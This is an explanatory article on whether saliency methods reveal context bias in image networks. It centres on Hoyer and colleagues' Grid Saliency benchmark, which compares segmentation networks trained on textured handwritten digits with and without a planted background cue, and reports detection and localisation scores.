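# Testing whether saliency methods reveal context bias by comparing networks trained on biased and unbiased data

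## Saliency maps, context bias and the reason for training two networks

A saliency map is an array that gives each part of an input a score for its importance to one prediction of a neural network. Some researchers call it an attribution map. A saliency method computes the map from a trained network and an input. For an image classifier, the map is usually a heatmap over the picture. People use these maps to check, among other things, whether a network recognises an object by the object itself or by its surroundings. One way to test whether the maps are fit for that purpose is to train two networks. Evaluators plant a known regularity in one network's training images, such as a particular background behind every example of a class, and keep it out of the other's. They then check whether the two networks' maps differ where they should.

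### Context bias

Context here means everything in an image outside the object whose class the network predicts. Much of it is useful. Boats tend to be on water, for example, and people also rely on the setting when an object is blurred or half hidden. Context becomes a problem when a network relies on it too heavily. Context bias is a network's reliance on context that appeared with a class in training but does not define the class. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of microwaves, most of which are photographed in kitchens, with a refrigerator, a sink and an oven in view. If each picture is labelled only "microwave", with no outline of where the microwave is, features of the refrigerator reduce the training error almost as well as features of the microwave do.

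If the test photographs also come from kitchens, the bias does not reduce accuracy and may even raise it. If a microwave is photographed outdoors, the network may fail to recognise it because the kitchen background it relied on is missing. The network can also make the opposite error and predict a refrigerator in a kitchen that contains only a microwave.

The imbalance in ordinary data can be extreme. In COCO-Stuff, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt Singh and colleagues' experiments from scratch and trained a standard classifier on COCO-Stuff. They scored it by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images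 that do not. For the 20 categories most dependent on a companion object, the classifier scored 65.0 when the companion was present and 23.9 when it was absent. The gap somewhat overstates the bias, because average precision falls as the images to be found become rarer, even if the classifier recognises them equally well. Only 9 test images show skis without a person, against 984 with one.

### How saliency methods compute their maps

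A saliency map is supposed to describe a particular network. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) distinguish the features a network uses from those that are informative in the data. The refrigerator is informative about the microwave whether or not a given network uses it. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its pixel values, and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$.

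The vanilla gradient measures how much the class score would change if one altered a pixel very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

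$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In a colour image, the gradient has three values at each pixel, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

Gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the derivative swings sharply between images that no person could tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

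$$M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In the trials, the maps were clearest when the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed them little further.

Averaging over close neighbours does not help where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ accounts for the entire rise. A background that on its own pushes a class score to its ceiling could drop out of a gradient map in the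 same way, which is awkward if strong context bias is what one hopes to find. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$M_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the example now yields $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full rise. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, which is called completeness. But the factor in front is zero wherever the image is as black as the baseline, so a black object or a black patch of background always scores zero.

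Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, let a signal return through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input $a$ was positive on the way forward and the signal $R$ arriving from the layer above is positive too:

$$R^{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{\text{above}}>0]\;R^{\text{above}}$$

An ordinary gradient imposes only the condition on $a$. The additional condition discards everything that would lower the score. This produces sharp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

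Grad-CAM works near the end of a convolutional network, where the layers hold a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some kind of pattern at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the weighted maps and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

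Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a picture of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for either class, whereas Grad-CAM marked the right animal for each. However, Grad-CAM's maps have lower resolution. In the networks VGG and AlexNet the grid is only 14 by 14, so a small piece of context can fall in the same cell as part of the object.

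Perturbation methods change the image and observe what happens to the prediction. One version searches for the smallest region that preserves it. In the formulation of Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, which builds on earlier work with classifiers, a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 keeps part of the image and replaces the rest with uninformative content $a$, such as a constant colour or a blur:

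$$M^* = \arg\min_M\; \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \max\big(S_c(x) - S_c(x\circ M + a\circ(1-M)),\,0\big)$$

The first term penalises the size of the mask, the second penalises any loss in the class score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need for that balance by computing the best smooth mask for each of several fixed areas and choosing the smallest area that keeps the score above a threshold. In both methods, the mask shows what is sufficient for the prediction. If the microwave and the refrigerator are each sufficient alone, the smallest region may contain only one of them, even though the network responds to both.

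Hoyer and colleagues compare their method with a modified version of integrated gradients. They leave out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ and take absolute values, so black pixels can receive a score, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

### Why one network is not enough

Suppose a network correctly labels a microwave in a kitchen and the saliency map marks only the microwave. The network may be unbiased and the map accurate, or the network may rely on the refrigerator and the map may be wrong. The map looks the same in both cases, and for an ordinary network nobody knows which pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the network from faults in the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the image.

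Common tests of saliency maps favor those that highlight the object. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that there was no ground truth and judged maps partly by visual coherence, such as whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Selvaraju and colleagues compared boxes drawn around the brightest regions of their maps with human-drawn boxes around the objects. These tests are reasonable for finding objects but unsuitable for detecting context bias, because a method that never marked anything outside the object would do well on them even if the network relied heavily on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed this problem in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their map also highlighted the leaf beneath it. Comparing the map with a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, even though the leaf may well have contributed to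 the prediction.

Another test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls. This at least tests the network itself, but an image with deleted pixels resembles nothing in the training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Gevaert and colleagues reduce this problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. They also warn against trusting a map because it makes sense to a person, since such a map may not reflect how the network works.

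Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, properties any sound method ought to have. One axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. This gives little protection against false alarms, meaning maps that mark context the network does not rely on. In practice a trained network's output changes at least slightly with almost every pixel, so the axiom rarely applies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, adds that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to image in advance. The axioms narrow the choice of formula without establishing that the chosen formula will expose a biased network.

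### Two networks and two kinds of image

If evaluators cannot determine what an ordinary network relies on, they can build networks they know more about. Real photographs are poorly suited to this because, as Hoyer and colleagues observe, their context biases are hard to measure and alter. For example, skateboards photographed without a person also appear from more varied angles, so a drop in accuracy on those pictures may not be due to the missing person. Evaluators therefore deliberately pair one class with a cue, which can be a texture, object, tag or background. They train the biased network on data in which the cue predicts the class. They train the reference network in the same way, except that in its data the cue is absent or carries no information about the class. Hoyer and colleagues used handwritten digits on textured backgrounds to build a benchmark of this kind for segmentation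 networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give both networks images with and without the cue. For each of the four combinations of network and image type, one can say beforehand what a good saliency method should produce.

| | Image with the cue | Image without the cue |
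|---|---|---|
| Biased network | The map marks the cue | The map differs from that of the reference network |
| Reference network | The map leaves the cue unmarked | The map marks what the network does use, normally the object |

When the biased network receives an image containing the cue, the saliency map should mark the cue. For Adebayo and colleagues, the ground truth is a map that marks only the cue. This standard is right if the cue alone decides the prediction, but too strict if the network also uses the object. A method can partly meet the requirement by showing that the network relies on context (detection) without showing which part of the context it relies on (localisation).

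The reference network must be tested on the same image, because some saliency methods may highlight a tag or a striking texture merely for its sharp edges. Such a method would appear to detect the bias in the biased network. We can detect this mistake only if the method also highlights that feature for the reference network, which does not rely on it.

It is hardest to define a good saliency map for images without the cue. The reference network's maps of these images provide a baseline with no planted cue involved. For the biased network, there may be nothing in the image to mark, even though the cue's absence can itself decide the prediction. If the cue always occupies the same corner, a good map might mark that corner even when it is empty. When its position varies, we can expect at most that the map differs visibly from the reference network's. Someone who inspects a network without suspecting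 the cue, and has no image that contains it, faces the same problem.

In Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain trained one network to tell cats from dogs on plain photographs and another on photographs in which every cat had a watermark in the corner. The two networks performed about equally well on 50 test images in which the cats also had the watermark. On images without it, the network trained with watermarks labelled almost everything a dog. Its saliency maps concentrated on the corner when the watermark was present. When it was absent, they did so less clearly, and a few missed the corner altogether.

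The test on images without watermarks is a behavioural check that shows, without saliency maps, whether a network uses the cue. It has to come before anyone scores a map, because a network trained on data with a planted cue may not learn that cue, perhaps because the object is easier to learn. If the network has not learned the cue, a map that leaves it unmarked is accurate. An evaluator who assumed the network was biased would wrongly count that map as a failure of the saliency method, and would credit a method that marked the cue.

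Hoyer and colleagues make the check by testing the biased network on unbiased data and looking for a loss of accuracy on the class that had the cue. Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to images instead. Where $j$ is the class paired with the cue, $x$ an image without the cue, $x^{+}$ the same image with it and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class, their spurious score is

$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

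This score is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the cue is added, among those the network had put in another class. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as biased if the score exceeds 0.85 and as normal if it stays below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. Networks in between belong to neither group, which is sensible because it would be hard to say how much of their saliency maps the cue should occupy.

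This kind of check describes the network's behaviour over many images but does not establish what decided any single prediction. Google PAIR had this problem with a third network, for which only half of the training cats had watermarks. The network mistook many cats without watermarks for dogs, and very few of the maps for those mistakes highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. The maps may have failed to show that the missing watermark mattered. But Google PAIR concedes that the network, having learned to use both the animal and the watermark, may have learned to recognise the animals poorly, in which case the maps were right not to highlight the corner.

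## Digits on textured backgrounds: a benchmark for segmentation networks

In Google PAIR's experiment, a network could learn many things from the pictures of cats and dogs besides the watermark, so its mistakes were hard to interpret. Hoyer and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, used much simpler pictures of handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. A digit has no natural surroundings, so any connection between a digit and its background comes from the experimenters.

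Hoyer and colleagues used segmentation networks, which label the digit's pixels separately from its surroundings instead of giving one label for the whole image, as a classifier does. This suits a study of context because one can test which surrounding pixels the digit's label depends on. They proposed a perturbation method, Grid Saliency, to find those pixels, and built the benchmark to compare it with three gradient methods.

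### The images and the planted textures

Each image is a greyscale square of 64 by 64 pixels. Hoyer and colleagues took a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, enlarged it to the full size of the image and used its shape as a stencil. One texture fills the digit, a second fills the upper half of the background and a third fills the lower half. Each image uses new random crops of textures from a pool of 25. The network has to assign each pixel to one of 11 classes, the ten digits and the background. Each training set contains 50,000 images and each test set 1,000.

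In the unbiased data, every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit. A network trained on these images serves as the reference. To introduce a bias, Hoyer and colleagues chose one digit and one texture and filled either the upper or the lower half of the background, picked at random, with that texture whenever the digit appeared. In the weakly biased version, the texture also appears behind the other digits, as often as any other texture. In the strongly biased version, it appears with no other digit.

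How much the texture gives away can be worked out if the ten digits are equally common and each half of an ordinary background is an independent draw from the 25 textures:

| Training set | Images of the chosen digit that have the texture behind them | Images of other digits that have it | Chance that an image with the texture shows the chosen digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 8% | 8% | 10% |
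| Weakly biased | 100% | 8% | 59% |
| Strongly biased | 100% | 0% | 100% |

"Weak" is therefore relative. A network using only the texture could still guess the digit correctly more than half the time.

Five of the 25 textures served as planted cues. Pairing each with all ten digits gives 50 pairs, each with a weak and a strong version. Hoyer and colleagues generated the training data from five random seeds, so an average for one biased digit covers five textures and five seeds. This guards against a result that holds by chance for only one combination of digit and texture.

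### Searching for the context a prediction needs

Grid Saliency adapts the search for the smallest sufficient region to segmentation. In a segmentation network, the score for class $c$ is itself an image: $f_c(x)$ contains one probability for each pixel. A second image, the request mask $R$, picks out the pixels whose label is in question. It is 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere. The context saliency map is the solution of

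$$M^*_{\text{context}} = \arg\min_M\; \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{\big\lVert R\circ\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(\tilde{x}),\,0\big)\big\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = x\circ M + p(x,R)\circ(1-M), \qquad p(x,R) = x\circ R + a\circ(1-R)$$

The picture $p(x,R)$ shows the digit alone on a plain background of colour $a$. The mask $M$ restores the original background pixels where it is 1 and leaves the plain colour where it is 0. $M$ changes nothing on the digit itself, which is already there, so the penalty on the mask's size pushes $M$ towards zero there and leaves a map of the context.

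As in the version for classifiers, the first term penalizes the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The second term now averages the fall in the probability of class $c$ over only the digit's pixels, counting any rise as zero. Dividing by $\lVert R\rVert_1$, the number of pixels in the digit, keeps large digits from counting more than small ones.

Suppose the pixels of a "2" have an average probability of 0.95 for the class "2" in the original image, and each loses 0.35 when plain grey surrounds the digit. With an empty mask, the second term is 0.35. If bringing back the upper half of the background restores the original probabilities, the second term falls to zero and only the mask penalty remains. This mask is then better than an empty one if the penalty is below 0.35. If the probabilities are just as high on plain grey, the best map is empty. Hoyer and colleagues accept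 an empty map as a valid answer because the network did not need the context, although redundant cues can also produce an empty map.

Hoyer and colleagues optimised the mask as a grid of 4 by 4 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, instead of setting each of the 4,096 pixels separately. Finer masks can pick out scattered pixels that change the output only because of quirks in the network. The search starts with 0.5 in every cell and takes 100 steps of gradient descent, resetting values below 0.2 to zero at each step. It then compares the result with an empty mask and keeps whichever gives the lower objective value.

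The plain colour must also be chosen with care, because a light digit on a light background would be hard for any network to detect. Hoyer and colleagues tried five shades from black to white for each image and used the one that gave the best prediction for the digit alone. If a map still marks context, the prediction suffered even on the most favourable shade. The networks were never trained on plain backgrounds, and this alone might worsen their predictions. But if that were the whole problem, the reference network's maps would also mark a lot of context.

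### The gradient methods in the same setting

For a fair comparison, the gradient methods also had to explain the label of the digit and no other part of the output. Hoyer and colleagues averaged the probability of the class over the digit and differentiated this average with respect to the image:

$$S(x,R,c)=\frac{\lVert R\circ f_c(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1},\qquad G(x)=\frac{\partial S(x,R,c)}{\partial x}$$

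From this gradient they computed three maps, which in a greyscale image take the form

$$M^{\text{VG}}=|G(x)|,\qquad M^{\text{SG}}=\Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}G(x+\varepsilon_k)\Big|,\qquad M^{\text{IG}}=\Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}G\big(\tfrac{k}{n}x\big)\Big|$$

for the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They set $n$ to 25 in both averages and used noise of 15% of the range of pixel values for SmoothGrad, which is within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. Finally, they multiplied each map by $1-R$ to remove the digit and averaged it over the same 16-by-16 blocks that Grid Saliency uses. The gradient maps therefore had the same resolution as their competitor and benefited from some smoothing.

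This version of integrated gradients omits the usual multiplication by the pixel's own value. It averages the prediction's sensitivity to each pixel as the image brightens from black to normal. Taking the absolute value then removes the distinction between pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it. The benchmark's result for integrated gradients applies to this variant, and the standard version might have done better or worse.

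A referee who reviewed Hoyer and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS doubted whether one could compare a perturbation method with gradient methods in this way. The two kinds of method do measure different things, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an existing pixel, whereas Grid Saliency removes whole blocks of background and looks for those that restore the network's output when put back. But someone checking for context bias would use either map to find out whether the network uses the background and, if so, which part. Judging both by how well they show this seems to me a fair test of usefulness, even if the gradient methods correctly compute what they define.

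### Two scores for a context map

To turn maps into numbers, Hoyer and colleagues defined one score for detection and one for localisation. Let $C$ be 1 on the true context, meaning everything outside the digit's true outline, and let $C_{\text{bias}}$ be 1 on the half of the image that contains the planted texture. The context bias detection score, CBD, is the average saliency over the context:

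$$\text{CBD}=\frac{\lVert C\circ M_{\text{context}}\rVert_1}{\lVert C\rVert_1}$$

The context bias localisation score, CBL, is the share of the context saliency that falls in the half with the planted texture:

$$\text{CBL}=\frac{\lVert C_{\text{bias}}\circ M_{\text{context}}\rVert_1}{\lVert C\circ M_{\text{context}}\rVert_1}$$

As an example, take a map of 4 by 4 cells in which the digit fills the four cells in the middle, shown as dots, and the planted texture fills the upper half of the background:

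$$M_{\text{context}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&1.0&0&0\\0&\cdot&\cdot&0\\0&\cdot&\cdot&0\\0&0&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 12 context cells have a total saliency of 2.4, so CBD is $2.4/12 = 0.20$. Of this total, 2.0 lies in the upper half, so CBL is $2.0/2.4 \approx 0.83$. If we turn the map upside down, CBD stays at 0.20 but CBL drops to 0.17, because most of the saliency is now in the wrong half. A map with the same value in every context cell has a CBL of 0.5, as does random marking on average.

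CBD has no ideal value. The texture covers half the background, but a network may rely on only a patch of it, and a good saliency map would then highlight a small area and have a low CBD. The score is informative only when compared with the score for the reference network or for digits that have no planted texture.

CBL has a different weakness. It does not measure how much saliency a map contains, so a map with only one faint cell of 0.2, in the correct half, gets a perfect CBL of 1.0 but a CBD of less than 0.02. CBL is undefined for an empty map (zero divided by zero), so any average must either leave such maps out or assign them a value by convention. If it leaves them out, a method that marks the correct half in a few images and nothing in the rest gets an excellent average. CBL should therefore be read together with CBD.

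### What the networks had learned

Before scoring any saliency maps, Hoyer and colleagues tested the biased networks on unbiased images. They measured segmentation quality by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels shared by a digit's predicted and true shapes divided by the number in at least one of them. The score is 1 when the two shapes match exactly.

Segmentation quality fell clearly for the biased digit without the texture, because the networks had come to rely on it. The fall was larger after training on the strongly biased data. Its size depended mainly on which digit carried the bias and hardly at all on which of the five textures Hoyer and colleagues had planted. If the networks relied about equally on all five textures, a saliency map that responds strongly to one and weakly to another probably reflects something about the textures rather than the networks' reliance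 on them.

Segmentation quality also fell for some digits without a planted texture, such as the four when the nine was the biased digit. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the unbiased test images, in which the nine's texture sometimes appears behind a four. Because the two digits look alike, the texture makes the network more likely to label the four as a nine.

### Which maps revealed the bias

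Hoyer and colleagues returned to biased test images for the saliency maps, so the biased digit always appeared on its texture. Under both weak and strong bias, Grid Saliency gave clearly higher CBD for the biased digit than for the other nine, and higher than for the same digit in the reference network. Under weak bias, CBD also tended to be higher for digits whose segmentation quality fell more, so the maps gave some indication of the degree of the bias.

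The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did not reliably reveal the bias. They gave the biased digit more context saliency than the other digits with some textures and less with others. Averaged over the five textures, these effects largely cancelled out and left no visible sign of the bias, although the spread between textures was large. The maps of biased and reference networks did differ, but someone who did not already know the texture could not have told what a high or low value meant. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of gradient methods to fine, high-contrast patterns. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies did not solve the problem.

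Integrated gradients depended much less on the texture and detected the biased digits about as well as Grid Saliency. But it gave high CBD to digits without a planted texture. A user would have to choose a threshold above which CBD counts as a sign of bias, and with weakly biased data the values on either side of that threshold are close together.

Not all of this excess is necessarily a false alarm. A segmentation network has to find the edge of the digit, and the pixels just outside the edge can affect its output even if it has learned nothing about textures. In a strongly biased network, the absence of the planted texture is also evidence for the other nine digits. The background may therefore influence the label of an unbiased digit, even though the dataset is built so that no texture favours any particular unbiased digit. The objection to integrated gradients still holds in practice,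 since values that are high everywhere do not help to find the biased class.

The methods differed most in localisation. Grid Saliency reached an average CBL above 0.9 on both the weakly and strongly biased data, while all three gradient methods stayed near the chance level of 0.5. Integrated gradients was slightly above chance. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad again varied with the texture, and for some textures they put more saliency in the wrong half.

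| Method | Detection of the biased digit | Localisation of the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Unreliable, changes direction with the texture | Near 0.5, sometimes favours the wrong half |
| SmoothGrad | Unreliable, changes direction with the texture | Near 0.5, sometimes favours the wrong half |
| Integrated gradients (without the input factor) | Good, but unbiased digits also score high | Slightly above 0.5 |
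| Grid Saliency | Good, with a clear gap to unbiased digits | Above 0.9 |

Integrated gradients shows why detection and localisation need separate scores. A user could detect from its maps that a network used the background for one digit, but could tell almost nothing about which half of the background was responsible.

### Other networks and other settings

The main results come from U-Net, an architecture that condenses an image into coarse features and then expands them back to full size. Its backbone, the part that extracts features, was VGG16. Hoyer and colleagues repeated the experiment on the weakly biased data with two other backbones, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. All three networks segmented the biased digit less well when its texture was missing. VGG16 segmented best overall and declined the least, so it was the least biased of the three, but Grid Saliency still detected its bias.

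The ranking of the methods was the same for every backbone. In every architecture, Grid Saliency and integrated gradients detected the bias, and Grid Saliency localised it best. However, the gradient methods' general level of context saliency varied between backbones for both biased and unbiased digits, so comparing raw scores across networks can be misleading.

Grid Saliency has more settings than a gradient does, so its results could reflect a poor or lucky choice of settings. Hoyer and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$, the step size of the search and the starting value of the mask. Performance changed smoothly and stayed similar over a broad range. The most important setting was $\lambda$, because a larger value produces a smaller marked region, which trades detection against localisation. For the main experiments, they had chosen the settings by monitoring the two terms of the objective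 and inspecting maps of a few images. Choosing by eye could favour settings that produce maps that look right, but because performance changed smoothly, the high scores are unlikely to depend on one exact choice.

### Street scenes without a known answer

Hoyer and colleagues then applied Grid Saliency to Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of urban streets with a class label for every pixel. They used 500 images and an existing network, DeepLabv3+, with a finer mask of 16 by 32 cells. For each large enough object, they recorded which classes the marked context belonged to and added up the saliency by class. As a baseline, they did the same for a band of fixed total area around the objects, whether or not the network used that area.

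Compared with this baseline, the maps for riders shifted from road, vegetation and buildings towards bicycles. Maps for cars concentrated on road, pavement and other cars, and maps for bicycles marked the pavement more than the road. Correct and mistaken labels also had different maps. The following shares are for riders and pedestrians:

| True class | Predicted class | Images | Bicycle | Building | Road |
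|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 13% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 12% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 9% |

When the network mislabelled a pedestrian as a rider, bicycles accounted for 18% of the context saliency, compared with 3% when it labelled a pedestrian correctly. This is what one would expect if bicycles make the network more likely to predict "rider". But nobody knows how much this network relied on bicycles, and nobody trained a second network on streets where riders and bicycles occur independently, so the result can't be checked against a known answer. Pedestrians mistaken for riders may also stand next to bicycles more often, in which case a map that marked nearby objects at random would show a similar difference. The band around the objects controls for this in the overall statistics, but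 not in the comparison of correct and mistaken labels.

Reliance on bicycles is not clearly a bias here, because a rider is by definition a person on a bicycle or similar vehicle. The bicycle therefore helps to define the class, unlike a texture behind a digit. The figures also exclude images with an empty map and images where the search failed to restore the prediction closely enough. They show what the context consisted of when the method found that it mattered, but not how often it mattered. The figures for some of the rarer mistakes are based on very few images, such as eight for cars labelled as motorcycles.

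A photograph from another collection, MS COCO, offers somewhat firmer evidence. A network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the map marked part of the surroundings as support for "horse". When Hoyer and colleagues removed the whole background, the network labelled the animal a cow. This confirms that the surroundings caused the error, but removing them all at once doesn't show whether the map picked the right part.

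### A mask that fits the cue

The same people designed both Grid Saliency and the benchmark on which it performed best, which is the strongest reason for caution about the result. They disclosed this and gave the gradient maps the same coarse grid. Still, the planted cue suits their method unusually well. The image divides into an upper and a lower half at pixel 32, and the mask's cells are 16 pixels high, so the boundary between the halves falls on a boundary between cells and no cell mixes the two background textures. The cue is also large, covering about eight of the 16 cells, excluding the area occupied by the digit.

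A CBL above 0.9 therefore shows that the method can choose correctly between two large regions, but not that it could find a small object or a tag. A cue of 8 by 8 pixels would fill a quarter of one cell, and the map could not separate it from the rest of the cell. A finer mask would help only up to a point, because Hoyer and colleagues chose the coarse one to avoid artefacts. They met the same limitation on Cityscapes, where they excluded small objects from the statistics because a single cell covered too much of a distant object's surroundings.

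Another referee of Hoyer and colleagues' paper found the method's superiority over the gradient methods convincing, but a third doubted that practitioners would have much use for the maps. Hoyer and colleagues suggest comparing how much different architectures rely on context, and collecting more images of situations where context misleads a network, such as cows on roads. For either purpose, a user would need to trust the maps on cues less clear-cut than one that fills half the image.

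### Evidence against a class

Grid Saliency also misses one kind of context bias by design. Hoyer and colleagues explain that their method looks only for supporting evidence, meaning context that is present and raises the score of the class in question. The nine's texture behind a four is opposing evidence because it lowers the score for "four", so the maps for the four did not show its effect.

Suppose the average probability of "four" over the digit is 0.4 with the nine's texture in the background and 0.9 on plain grey, and that removing the texture raises the probability at every pixel. The change is then a gain, so $\max(0.4-0.9,\,0)=0$ and the second term of the objective is zero for an empty mask. Restoring any part of the background would only add to the first term, so the search returns an empty map, even though the background more than halved the probability of the correct class.

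Computing the map for a different class partly avoids this problem. If the network has labelled the pixels of a four as "nine", a map for "nine" should mark the texture, because removing the texture lowers the score for "nine". The cow example works this way, since its map is for the wrong label. But this approach requires an actual mistake, or at least a suspicion about which other class's score the texture raises. A texture that only lowers the network's confidence in "four" would not appear in a map for "four".

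The choice of test images also contributed to the gap. In the strongly biased data, the nine's texture never appears behind a four, so the maps could not show the harm. In the weakly biased data, it appears behind only about 8% of the fours, so an average over all fours would show little of the harm even if the maps captured it.

Some later methods for medical images separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) applies signed gradients to a network that separates blood vessels from background in three-dimensional scans, and treats positive values as evidence for "vessel" and negative values as evidence for "background". However, a negative gradient means that brightening the point would lower the vessel score, and the point at its present brightness may not count against a vessel. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method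 for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) presents maps with positive, negative and irrelevant regions and measures their effect as a change in the overlap between predicted and reference shapes. Such a map could in principle mark the nine's texture as harmful to the prediction of a four. The benchmark's gradient methods cannot do this because they take absolute values, which mix support with opposition.

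### Later use of the digits and the scores

At least one other group has used the dataset. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) extended Grad-CAM to segmentation at about the same time as Hoyer and colleagues developed their method. Their Seg-Grad-CAM replaces the single class score with the sum of the scores over a chosen set of pixels and otherwise works like Grad-CAM. They tried it on Cityscapes, where a map for the sky highlighted a tree most strongly, and planned a quantitative test on synthetic data. Their published code includes a notebook for training a network on the textured digits, there named TextureMNIST, and applying Seg-Grad-CAM to that network.

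A test with a known cue would be especially valuable for Seg-Grad-CAM. The chosen pixels affect only the weights of the feature maps, and the method then displays those maps across the whole image. As Vinogradova and colleagues point out, the result can extend beyond the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the chosen pixels. The formula might therefore produce a false sign of context bias by marking background that could not have affected the label.

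Later papers tried to correct this but did not test their corrections on the digits. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023) restores spatial information that Seg-Grad-CAM discards, and its maps were compared by eye with those of RISE, a perturbation method. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar correction and applies it to Cityscapes and medical images. Agreement with another saliency method is some evidence for a map, but both methods could be wrong about the same background.

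Few researchers appear to have used the benchmark. Bosch Research's *GridSaliency-ToyDatasetGen* (2019), the code that generates the images, was last updated in November 2019. A directory record from October 2024 lists 11 stars and one copy by another user, and Bosch has archived the project. The narrow choice of methods and the small size of the field may be among the reasons. Gipiškis (2025), in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, still finds far fewer explanation techniques for segmentation than for classification. He also shows that small changes to an image can make a segmentation network's saliency map take on an arbitrary form, which is another reason not to trust a map just because it looks plausible.

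In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) likewise complain that people almost always judge segmentation maps by visual plausibility. Their benchmark tests three existing networks on ordinary photographs, without planted cues. For each map, they cover the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside the object and measure how far the object's average class probability falls, relative to its original value. They then do the same with the top-ranked 20% outside the object. The leakage score is the size of the second change divided by the size of the first, and they regard a low score as good.

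In these tests, a method that covers blocks of the image and records the drop in probability was the best at finding important pixels inside the object, ahead of the gradient methods. This matches Hoyer and colleagues' ranking, although the test also works by covering pixels, which favours this method.

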